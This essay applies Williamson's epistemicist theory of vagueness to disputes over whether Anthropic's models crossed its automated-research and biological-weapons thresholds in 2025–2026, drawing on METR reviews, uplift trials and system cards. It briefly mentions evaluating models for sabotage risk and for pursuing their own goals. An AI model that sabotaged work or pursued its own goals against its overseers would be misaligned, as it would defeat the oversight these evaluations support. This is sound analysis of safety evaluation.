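### Why nobody can find the cutoff

Williamson's explanation of our ignorance starts with a limit on what we can tell by looking. Suppose a woman looks across a stadium with exactly 20,000 people in it. She can see that there are more than a few thousand and fewer than a hundred thousand. If she guesses 20,000, she will be right, but she won't know it, because she would have made the same guess if a few dozen people had stayed at home. Williamson thinks that knowing something requires being safe from error, meaning that one could not easily have been wrong.

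He turns this into a margin-for-error principle. A margin for error is the distance from the boundary that a case must have before one can know on which side it lies. In general terms:

If someone knows that *p* in one case, then *p* is true in every case that is sufficiently close to it.

What counts as sufficiently close depends on the method. A turnstile has a smaller margin than a glance. Let us say that the woman's margin is 200 people. Write A(*n*) for "there are at least *n* people in the stadium" and K for "she knows that". The principle then gives:

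For every *n*, if K A(*n*), then A(*n* + 200).

If she knows that there are at least *n* people, that claim must still hold with 200 fewer, so there must be at least *n* + 200. In a crowd of 20,000, she can know at most that there are at least 19,800.

Many philosophers have also found it plausible that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it. They call this the KK principle. It causes trouble here. Suppose the woman knows what her margin is and draws the logical consequences of what she knows. She starts with something very modest:

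1. K A(100). She knows that there are at least 100 people.
2. K K A(100). By the KK principle, she knows that she knows this.
3. K (if K A(100), then A(300)). She knows how her margin works.
4. K A(300). She puts lines 2 and 3 together.

She can now go through the same steps starting from 300, then from 500, and so on. After 100 rounds she knows that there are at least 20,100 people in the stadium. But there are only 20,000, and nobody can know something false.

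Williamson responds by giving up the KK principle. He argues that knowing that one knows something is a further piece of knowledge, which requires its own margin. One could instead deny that she knows her margin, but she might have read a study of how well people estimate crowds. One could also deny that careful deduction from what one knows yields more knowledge, but that would undermine mathematics.

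With 20,000 people in the stadium and a margin of 200, the woman can know that there are at least 19,800. To know that she knows a figure, she must still know it in the closest cases, including one where the crowd is only 19,800. In that case, the most she could know is that there are at least 19,600. So 19,600 is the highest figure she can know that she knows, and one more layer lowers it to 19,400. In general, with *N* people and a margin of *m*, the highest figure someone can know with *k* layers of knowledge is *N* − *km*.

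An evaluator could likewise know that a model was below a threshold without being able to know that she knew it. Her verdict would be sound, but she would struggle to defend it against someone who kept asking whether she was sure.

### Small shifts in the use of a word

The stadium principle cannot explain why nobody knows the cutoff for a vague word, because it relies on the fact that there could easily have been more or fewer people in the stadium. Williamson, in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, considers the borderline case of whether 17 is a small number. If 17 is small, it is necessarily small, so someone who correctly guesses that it is small is in no danger of being wrong, at least if we hold the meaning of "small" fixed. As Dorr puts it, no principle of this form can explain why we fail to know a necessary truth.

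Williamson's solution is to let the meaning vary. He distinguishes worldly differences between two cases from semantic ones. If Jack has less hair in one case than in the other, that is a worldly difference, and it may make "Jack is bald" true in one and false in the other. But suppose Jack has exactly the same hair in both, and people use "bald" very slightly differently. In one case the sentence means that Jack is bald. In the other it means that he is bald\*, which takes slightly less hair. No speaker would notice the difference, but the sentence might be true in one case and false in the other. The revised principle is roughly this:

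A person's judgement counts as knowledge only if it is also true in every sufficiently close case where she makes it, including cases where her words mean something slightly different.

Suppose our usage puts the cutoff for "tall" at 1,803 millimetres, but tiny changes in usage could easily have put it anywhere from 1,783 to 1,823. A man of 1,810 millimetres is tall. Someone who says so is right, but she doesn't know that he is tall. If the cutoff had been 1,815, she would have said the same words and been wrong. She can know that a man is tall only if he measures at least 1,823 millimetres, and she can know that he is not tall only if he measures less than 1,783.

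Williamson argues that we need something like this anyway, to explain why a lucky guess in mathematics is not knowledge. A mathematical truth could not have been false, so a test based only on whether the facts could have been different would count a correct guess as safe. But Dorr mentions an alternative from the British philosopher Mark Sainsbury, which is to ask whether the mechanism that produced a belief could easily have produced a false one. Guessing clearly could, because it could have led the same person to accept some other mathematical claim that was false. This explains the mathematical case without supposing that any word might have changed its meaning, so the case gives Williamson only limited support.

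The explanation also implies that "clearly" is vague. Roughly, Williamson counts a truth as definite if vagueness does not prevent anyone from knowing it. In the example, the clearly tall men start at 1,823 millimetres. But that figure depends on how far our usage could *easily* have drifted, and nobody can say exactly where "easily" stops applying. Even if someone judged correctly that a man of 1,823 millimetres was clearly tall, she would need a further margin to know it. So nobody can pick out the first clearly tall man in the row, any more than the first tall one. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and Williamson (1997), in *Précis of 'Vagueness'*, claims that his explanation predicts it. Anthropic's promise to report on models "clearly exceeding" an earlier one would therefore have been inexact even if everyone had agreed on how to measure capability.

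### Objections to the explanation

The philosopher Mario Gómez-Torrente has argued that margins for error have unacceptable consequences. Each layer of knowledge requires some additional distance from the cutoff. If a layer requires 20 millimetres, nobody can have more than nine layers of knowledge that a man of two metres is tall, because he is only 197 millimetres above the cutoff. The objection is that we surely know that a man with no hair is bald, know that we know it, and so on without limit. If that were right, and if we also knew the margin principle at every layer, we could show that men with full heads of hair are bald.

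Williamson responds by denying that the layers go on forever, even in the clearest cases. This is easier to accept than it sounds. Hardly anyone has had a belief with ten layers, let alone tested an intuition about one, and "of course I know that I know it" supports only the second layer. The principles may have other problems. *Williamson's master argument on vagueness* (2004) argues that they do not explain our ignorance, and that someone could use them to undermine one of Williamson's own premises.

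In a 2008 paper, Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor grant for most of the discussion that vague words have cutoffs, but they deny that knowledge has to be safe from changes in meaning. Suppose a club's rules define a "senior member" as someone who joined at least ten years ago. Ann has read the rules and knows that Bob, who joined eleven years ago, is a senior member. This morning, without her knowing, the committee came within one vote of changing ten years to twelve. If the motion had passed, Ann would still have said "Bob is a senior member", and she would have been wrong. Yet the motion failed, and it seems that she still knows he is one.

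The natural reply is that a change in the rules is not close in the relevant sense, since Williamson is concerned with gradual shifts in usage that nobody could notice, not with votes. But the vote could have gone the other way, perhaps more easily than the usage of "tall" could have drifted. Williamson's explanation is incomplete until he says why the drift counts and the vote doesn't. Dorr has a related doubt. If there is a fact about whether chartreuse is yellow, he asks, is it plausible that no way of forming beliefs could get it right here without also going wrong wherever people use the words slightly differently?

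Juhani Yli-Vakkuri has found a sentence that no shift in usage could make false, although nobody can know that it is true. If Jack is a borderline case but is in fact bald, an example is "If people use 'bald' in such-and-such ways, then Jack is bald", where the first part fully describes our actual usage. In a close case where people use the word differently, the first part is false, so the whole sentence is true by the standard logic of "if". In a close case where they use it in the same way, the sentence means the same and is again true. Williamson concedes that shifts in usage don't explain this case directly. He argues that the description of our usage is definitely true, so the whole sentence is borderline only because "Jack is bald" is borderline, and a shift in usage could make "Jack is bald" false. He compares a person who believes the whole sentence with one who irrationally accepts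 a mathematical claim that happens to be true. This seems a reasonable repair, although it complicates his account.

Wright objects that an ordinary margin for error explains too little. It may explain why we cannot know that the cutoff is at a particular point, but not why we also cannot know, of many nearby points, that it is *not* there. Allowing the meaning to vary explains this as well. In the earlier example, the cutoff is not at 1,810 millimetres, but it could easily have been, so nobody can know that it isn't.

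Wright's example of the canes is harder to answer. A row of canes runs from under 5 feet 6 inches to over 6 feet 6 inches, each a sixteenth of an inch longer than the last. Nobody could pick out by eye the first cane that is at least six feet long, but anyone could do it with a tape measure. Wright concludes that Williamson has at most shown that we cannot find the cutoff for "tall" by our usual methods, and there might be a better method.

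An epistemicist can argue that we know a tape measure is the right instrument for "less than six feet long" because we know what the phrase stands for. For "tall", we would need an instrument that detects which cutoff our usage has fixed, and nobody knows how usage fixes one. Williamson (1996), in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness*, replies that grasping what we say does not reveal whether it is true. Still, this shows only that we cannot find the cutoff with any method we know of. Williamson has a weaker case for saying that nobody ever could, since we might be able to calculate the cutoff if someone discovered how usage fixes it.

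Wright also asks what epistemicists make of words such as "roughly" and "about", which people add to be less precise. For an epistemicist, Anthropic's limit of "about" five times the cost of its researchers is an exact figure that nobody at Anthropic knows. The epistemicist can say that "about" still makes the sentence true in a wider range of cases, but it is odd to think that a company trying to leave itself some leeway set an exact limit.

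### Whether speakers need a hidden cutoff

MacFarlane argues against the cutoffs themselves, starting from how people communicate. A speaker intends her audience to recognise what she is asserting. This requirement alone is compatible with epistemicism, because people can understand that one building is taller than another without knowing the height of either. In the same way, they could understand "George is tall" as the claim that he exceeds the cutoff for tallness, whatever it is.

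MacFarlane thinks the problem is that speakers are free to move the cutoff. He imagines eleven apples on a table, from 52 to 92 millimetres across. Someone can ask for "the large apple", counting only the biggest as large, or for "a few of the large apples", counting several. Both requests are correct English, and the speaker usually has no exact size in mind for the audience to recognise. If she calls an 85-millimetre apple large and an 80-millimetre one not large, and nobody objects, they have agreed on those limits. MacFarlane thinks there is no further fact about where between 80 and 85 millimetres the cutoff lies, so nobody can be ignorant of it.

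An epistemicist could say that everyone can think of the cutoff as "the cutoff in force in this conversation". MacFarlane considers this an empty description. If someone says "That's a nice one" and gives no hint of what she is talking about, her listener does not understand her just because he can think of it as "the thing she meant". But the people around the table know much more than that listener. They know the cutoff to within five millimetres, and perhaps that is enough for them to understand each other. MacFarlane could reply that, if so, the exact cutoff plays no part in their understanding. Williamson would keep it anyway, because classical logic requires it. Most of his rivals face the same objection, since it also counts against theories that replace one hidden boundary with two, or with a scale of degrees.

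The argument is especially strong for safety frameworks. If the people who wrote "significantly" had no exact level in mind, and readers cannot work one out, MacFarlane would say that the policy has only the limits everyone accepts. A later ruling on a model that falls between those limits would, on his view, set a new one.

Some epistemicists might be willing to give up the single cutoff but keep bivalence. Watson (2026), in the *Organon F* paper *Vagueness*, argues that epistemicism need not conflict with our intuition that tiny changes don't matter or commit us to sharp borderlines, although even its defenders usually accept that it does both.

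Watson argues that the intuition comes from imagining a man growing by just a little bit, not by exactly one millimetre. We conclude that people a little taller than someone who isn't tall are not tall either. This is a generalisation like "dogs bark", which is true even though some dogs don't. A sorites argument needs every step to hold, so it cannot rest on a generalisation that allows exceptions. An epistemicist can therefore accept the intuition and still reject the premise that leads to paradox.

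Watson suggests that within the grey zone, the cases a vague word applies to are scattered irregularly among those it doesn't apply to. Each statement applying the word to one of these cases is still either true or false, and nobody can know which, but no line separates, for example, tall people from everyone else. Watson says we should expect this if meaning depends on use, and it removes the puzzle of how messy usage could produce one neat cutoff.

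But it doesn't remove every sudden change. Somewhere in the row of 501 men, a man who is not tall must still stand next to one who is, and scattering only means that this may happen several times. It also means that a man could be tall while someone slightly taller was not. This contradicts the principle that anyone taller than a tall man is tall, which seems much more certain than any claim about whether cutoffs exist. For a safety framework, the equivalent would be a model that had crossed a capability threshold while a slightly more capable one had not.

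## The dispute over Anthropic's automated-research threshold

Anthropic judged in February, April and August 2026 that its models had not crossed its automated-research threshold. In November it gave two more verdicts, one that the threshold had not been crossed and one that it had. METR reviewed the company's February and August Risk Reports. Both times it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but objected to how Anthropic had argued for its position or described it.

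### February: a survey of 16 staff

On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, which was then the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If it had decided that the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk that day anyway, as it had promised. A wrong decision would therefore have mattered less than the policy's wording suggests.

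The main evidence was a survey of 16 staff, which Anthropic also cited in its February Risk Report when arguing that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and concluded that the survey offered little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

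The small sample is a bigger problem than the missing answer. Suppose Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and all of them had answered no. That result would still have been just compatible with one employee in six disagreeing. If 17% of the whole staff would have said yes, a random sample of 16 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. With 15 answers, the same chance corresponds to 18% of the staff. Even a survey of the entire company would only have recorded what people believed about the model.

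METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could become dangerous by greatly speeding up AI research, even before it could take over the work completely.

METR would probably have rejected the claim that the risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the claim because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. Anthropic planned to change its report in response to the criticism, but METR still held in its updated review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

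### April: faster progress and its cause

Before its next verdict, Anthropic rewrote the threshold around the speed of AI progress. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, Anthropic concluded that AI had not compressed two years of progress into one, but it held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". Its staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks by then.

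This time Anthropic surveyed 18 staff and estimated that the model made its people roughly four times as productive. A simple model in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, suggests that even a gain this large would not be enough to double the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, though not on its investigation of Anthropic.

Her model has two steps, which we can follow using Anthropic's example. In a baseline year, computing power and better methods each contribute a threefold gain, so the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grows only threefold, better methods have to supply the other factor of 27, which is three baseline years of gains from better methods (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

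The second step concerns the researchers, who need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally. On that assumption, methods improve three times as fast only if researchers get through nine times as much work. If AI multiplies researchers' output by *u*, the overall pace rises by a factor of:

*r* = (1 + √*u*) / 2

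When *u* is 4, *r* is 1.5, and the pace doubles only when *u* reaches 9. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that doubling the pace requires a productivity gain of between four and nine times, rising to perhaps ten as researchers use up the easier ideas. A fourfold gain is at the bottom of that range, so the productivity estimate fits Anthropic's verdict fairly well, especially if staff overestimated how much the model helped them.

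The trend in capabilities was more awkward for Anthropic. The company tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmark scores from the research group Epoch AI. Mythos Preview improved on its predecessors by more than the earlier trend implied, and Anthropic attributed the extra gain to factors other than AI-accelerated research. Because a speed-up counts towards the threshold only if automation plausibly explains it, this attribution was enough to support a negative verdict, however large the speed-up.

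Dividing the credit this way is hard. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher later told METR that staff were testing many more ideas with AI help, including some they would once have skipped because they took days to code. If one of those extra experiments produces a better training method, a human had the idea but might never have tested it without AI. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speed-up. METR's later findings give Anthropic some support, since METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, shortly before Mythos Preview appeared.

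Observers could also doubt that the trend had changed at all. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone who looks only at public models can see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, though he was always sceptical of that reading. One unusually strong model could not settle the matter, but later models, some of which Anthropic never released, made a lasting change look more likely than a one-off jump.

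### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic also had a model it called "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and which it did not plan to release, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

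In the public version of the report, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version, in which the company was less definite. Brinsa describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

Brinsa reports that METR also derived a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

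If the threshold is taken literally, 1.97 falls just below it. In Anthropic's example, 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold, a difference too small for anyone to measure in a year of AI progress.

If the estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3, which is modest for a quantity like this, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 46%. Anthropic thought the estimate was probably too high, and if we lower the centre to 1.8 to reflect that, the chance falls to about 25%. In either case, it would be reasonable to call a crossing plausible, and misleading to report only that the factor was below two.

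METR reached a similar conclusion in its review of 5 November. It thought the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly already crossed what METR calls the company's "early warning threshold". METR and Anthropic were working from the same private figures and interpreted them in fairly similar ways. METR mostly objected that too little of the uncertainty had reached the public.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

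On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It draws on a visit from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

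METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The benchmark evidence for this comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and the answer depends heavily on how one analyses it:

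| Analysis | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The alternative analyses change other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. The 1.9 in the table is a different measurement from the 1.97 in METR's review, which came from another indicator and applied to July.

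METR offers two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also notes that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow for a period before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. The threshold wording in force since July compares the new pace with the fastest extended pace before AI contributed significantly, so doubling an unusually slow pace might not meet it.

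METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October, but considered this figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the matter.

Even if METR is right about the doubling and the 80%, Anthropic's models may not have crossed the threshold. Suppose the pace has doubled and 80% of the extra speed would disappear without AI. Progress without AI would then run at 1.2 times the old pace, so AI would have multiplied the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67. The July wording also requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and 1.67 falls short. With the same 80% share, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.67 times the old one to meet that requirement. METR would not have been surprised by a figure that high, but it was not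 METR's best guess.

Cotra, who had seen only the public version of the study, came to a different conclusion and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She compared the pace of progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and on that comparison a doubling mostly due to AI does look sufficient. The study estimated the acceleration, and Cotra applied the policy to that estimate, so she also had to decide which baseline to use and how much certainty to require.

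Employees' estimates of their own speedup had risen sharply since April. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra's simple model turns a twelvefold gain into an overall pace of about 2.2 times the baseline, close to METR's estimate. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the agreement could be a coincidence, since Cotra's assumption about labour and experiments is a guess.

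Some outsiders had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic had been publishing higher estimates for some weeks, at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later one for a Haiku model. Part of the rise to METR's 1.9 came from adding unreleased models to the data, so the rising estimates do not show that progress itself sped up by that much over the autumn.

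The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the material could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

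With full access, readers could have seen why METR settled on a figure near two when some analyses of the published index gave 1.1 or 1.4. The uncertainty would have remained, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Two verdicts in November

Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time and had filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. In a 6 November post, Cotra quoted the company's warning to investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus and declared the threshold met, based on the expected future models and overall rate of progress that Zinner describes.

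But in its November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the threshold had not been met, though it admitted uncertainty. The company seemed at first to have contradicted itself within a month.

The policy's July wording can reconcile the two, because it counts progress at the doubled pace if Anthropic either observes or expects it. Suppose the pace measured over the past year was 1.9 times the baseline, and Anthropic forecasts 2.3 times for its next models. Anthropic could accurately report that nothing its current models have done meets the threshold, and still declare the threshold met because it expects a doubling, provided the other conditions hold.

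This works only if the verdict on Mythos 5.2 concerned what AI had already achieved. An "observe or expect" test is not met only when both parts are not met. If Anthropic meant in the system card that it neither observed nor expected a doubling, the card and the prospectus conflict, unless the company's expectations changed between the two. The words "not met" alone do not show whether the verdict covered Anthropic's expectations or only what AI had already achieved.

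The two documents also have different purposes. A system card describes a particular model and helps people judge whether it is safe to deploy. A prospectus is for investors, who care about what will happen to the company after they buy its shares and may sue if the prospectus leaves out a serious risk. So it is natural for a company to give more weight to forecasts in a prospectus. But the policy has only one automated-research threshold, and its standard does not vary with the audience.

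The forecast had reasonable grounds. The July wording requires that further acceleration "seems likely", and METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent it over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take this finding largely on trust.

Cotra's argument about diminishing returns gives some reason for caution. As researchers use up the easier ideas, each further improvement takes more work, and a company cannot hire fast enough to compensate. AI therefore has to keep adding more to researchers' output just to hold progress at its new pace. If the next models were only slightly more useful than the current ones, progress could slow again, and Anthropic's expectation would have been wrong even if its measurements were right.

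The threshold's other condition, that Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff, seemed further from being met. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. But some researchers described "signs of life" that suggested to them that such contributions could come soon.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's benchmarks were becoming less informative. METR noted that models were approaching the maximum score on many of them, which left little room to show improvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) found that the research abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure. As this happens more often, a verdict on the threshold will depend more on what Anthropic expects and less on what anyone has observed.

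## Disputes over biological and cyber thresholds

Anthropic reached definite verdicts on automated research, but it did not reach one on weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It applied stronger safeguards to the model and said it had "not yet determined" whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

### Claude Opus 4 and the uplift trial

The threshold preceded the current one for known weapons and had much the same wording, but it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed the safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included filters that block certain answers about such weapons and tighter protection against theft of the model. Anthropic explained that its policy also required these safeguards if the company had not yet determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Doubt was therefore enough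 to require them, so the decision to apply them was less voluntary than the company suggests by calling it a precaution.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) words the threshold in two slightly different ways. The main text refers to helping people "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, but a footnote has "obtaining, producing, or deploying". Under the footnote's wording, a model that helped only with obtaining a weapon would cross the threshold. The difference matters because Anthropic's main experiment with human participants was about acquiring a weapon.

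In that experiment, which Anthropic describes in the system card for Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write an acquisition plan. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Score as a multiple of the internet-only group's |
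|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic still decided that the result was too close to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

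This was reasonable because the groups were small. If the ±13 points describe how much individual scores varied, and each group had nine people, the ratio of 2.53 has a standard error of about 0.47, so the true figure could easily be above 2.8. If they describe the uncertainty in the averages, the ratio is even less certain.

The trial could not have reached the upper level, however, which was a fivefold uplift. The internet-only group averaged 25%, so even perfect scores from everyone with the model would have made the ratio only four. Anthropic also mentioned a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative, but if that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was impossible too. The trial could have helped to clear Opus 4, but it could not have shown that the model posed significant additional risk by the company's own measure. Writing a plan is also a weak substitute for carrying one out, which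 takes materials, persistence and practical skill.

Other tests gave mixed results. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would count towards ruling a model out, a score above 80% would count towards ruling it in, and anything in between would require more testing. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, it outperformed experts on 17, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern and one fewer than the previous model. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, between the two thresholds, but Anthropic was willing to rule it out.

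The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) advises Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. For Opus 4, the company already had numbers for most of its tests but lacked a rule for combining them. A quantitative threshold would have helped only if it had also specified which test counted.

The journalist Garrison Lovely objected to the release on different grounds. In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Lovely pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and cited an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered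 the tests that would warn of that level. The main version history on Anthropic's website did not flag the change, but a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page discussed it.

Lovely's charge is that Anthropic broke a promise, which could be true whether or not Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. But the charge does bear on Anthropic's claim to have ruled out any need for ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic conceded in the system card that its work on the dangers at that level was "still preliminary". A company can rule out a loosely defined level only if the model is far below every plausible version of it, as Anthropic believed Opus 4 was.

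### The "zone of ambiguity"

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that capability levels set in advance were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company was unsure whether they had passed it. It gave biological risk as its example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

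This happens with any test of a skill that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. They expect 95% of models above the threshold to pass a test, and 60% of models below it. If the model fails, the chance that it has crossed falls to about 5%, which nearly rules it out. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 40%. Anthropic got clear answers from such tests when early models failed them, but the answers became less clear as the models improved.

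Anthropic supported a large trial in a working laboratory to get better evidence. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finished, the company had more powerful models. If an old model had greatly helped novices in the laboratory, a better one presumably would too. But a finding that the old model gave little help would have revealed little about its successor, and Anthropic would have needed such a finding to conclude that a new model had not crossed the threshold.

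Anthropic blamed the zone on the immature science of evaluation. Despite its name, the zone has little to do with words that have two meanings. Anthropic also regretted a political drawback, since a company unsure about its own model can hardly use the verdict to persuade governments and competitors to act.

Anthropic has since become more definite about whether its models pass the threshold for known weapons. In June 2026, the company still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passed, and said it would treat Claude Mythos 5 as if it had. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, a later model, Anthropic judged that the model had the capabilities. The answer made little difference by then, because the company had been applying ASL-3 safeguards to its leading models since Opus 4.

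### Novel weapons and a change of wording

The threshold for novel weapons became the difficult one. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed the test from whether a model could "significantly help" to whether it could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic said the revision would better track the danger it had in mind. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic presented the change as a clarification.

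Two weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not meet the newly worded threshold, calling this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". In the same system card, Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is close to the old threshold, but it may not be a full admission that the model met it, because the old wording covered more destructive weapons and teams with fewer resources. Still, the change seems to be more than a clarification, because significant help used to be the test and no longer is. The timing alone does not show that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid a positive verdict.

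The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from an exercise in defensive biology. Six teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

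With only six teams, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference once everyone had the model. They would do so less often if specialists kept a large advantage, so the result is some evidence that the model made up for missing expertise. But all six teams used Mythos 5, so there was no comparison group to show how the generalists would have ranked without it.

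However, reviewers rarely considered the model's ideas genuinely new. It sometimes carried out plans even after identifying flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan a catastrophic attack, and all of their plans had critical gaps. Anthropic gave less weight to impressive results from short tests because AI tends to do worse in real work than in well-specified exercises. Anthropic could not check whether the model's biological designs would work.

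Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace most forms of world-class expertise, but that this "may now be possible in a few areas". Whether the model has crossed the threshold therefore depends partly on how much expertise it must replace before it "functionally substitutes" for the experts. If an attack requires a dozen specialists and the model can stand in for two, an attacker who has none must still recruit ten, while an attacker who lacks only those two no longer faces a barrier. Better evidence about what attackers lack would help, but someone would still have to decide which attackers the threshold is about.

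Anthropic added safeguards despite its negative verdict. Fable 5, the public version of the model, hands requests about advanced biology to a less capable model, and only vetted users can use the full biological abilities of Mythos 5. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic added protections for both weapons thresholds, though it judged that the model met only one. A positive verdict might have required little more of the company. GovAI notes that version 3.0 of the policy commits Anthropic to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, and the company was already applying those. The larger remaining risk was theft, as Anthropic thought that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting access to the unprotected model.

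Anthropic reached the same verdict in later system cards. It judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold, but this added little because the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5. Mythos 5.1 was a harder case. Anthropic placed it below the threshold "with some uncertainty" and released its public version with the same biological safeguards as before. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, highlights how much the verdict depended on tests that need human participants. Such tests take time to organise, so they are likely to fall behind the models, as the laboratory trial did.

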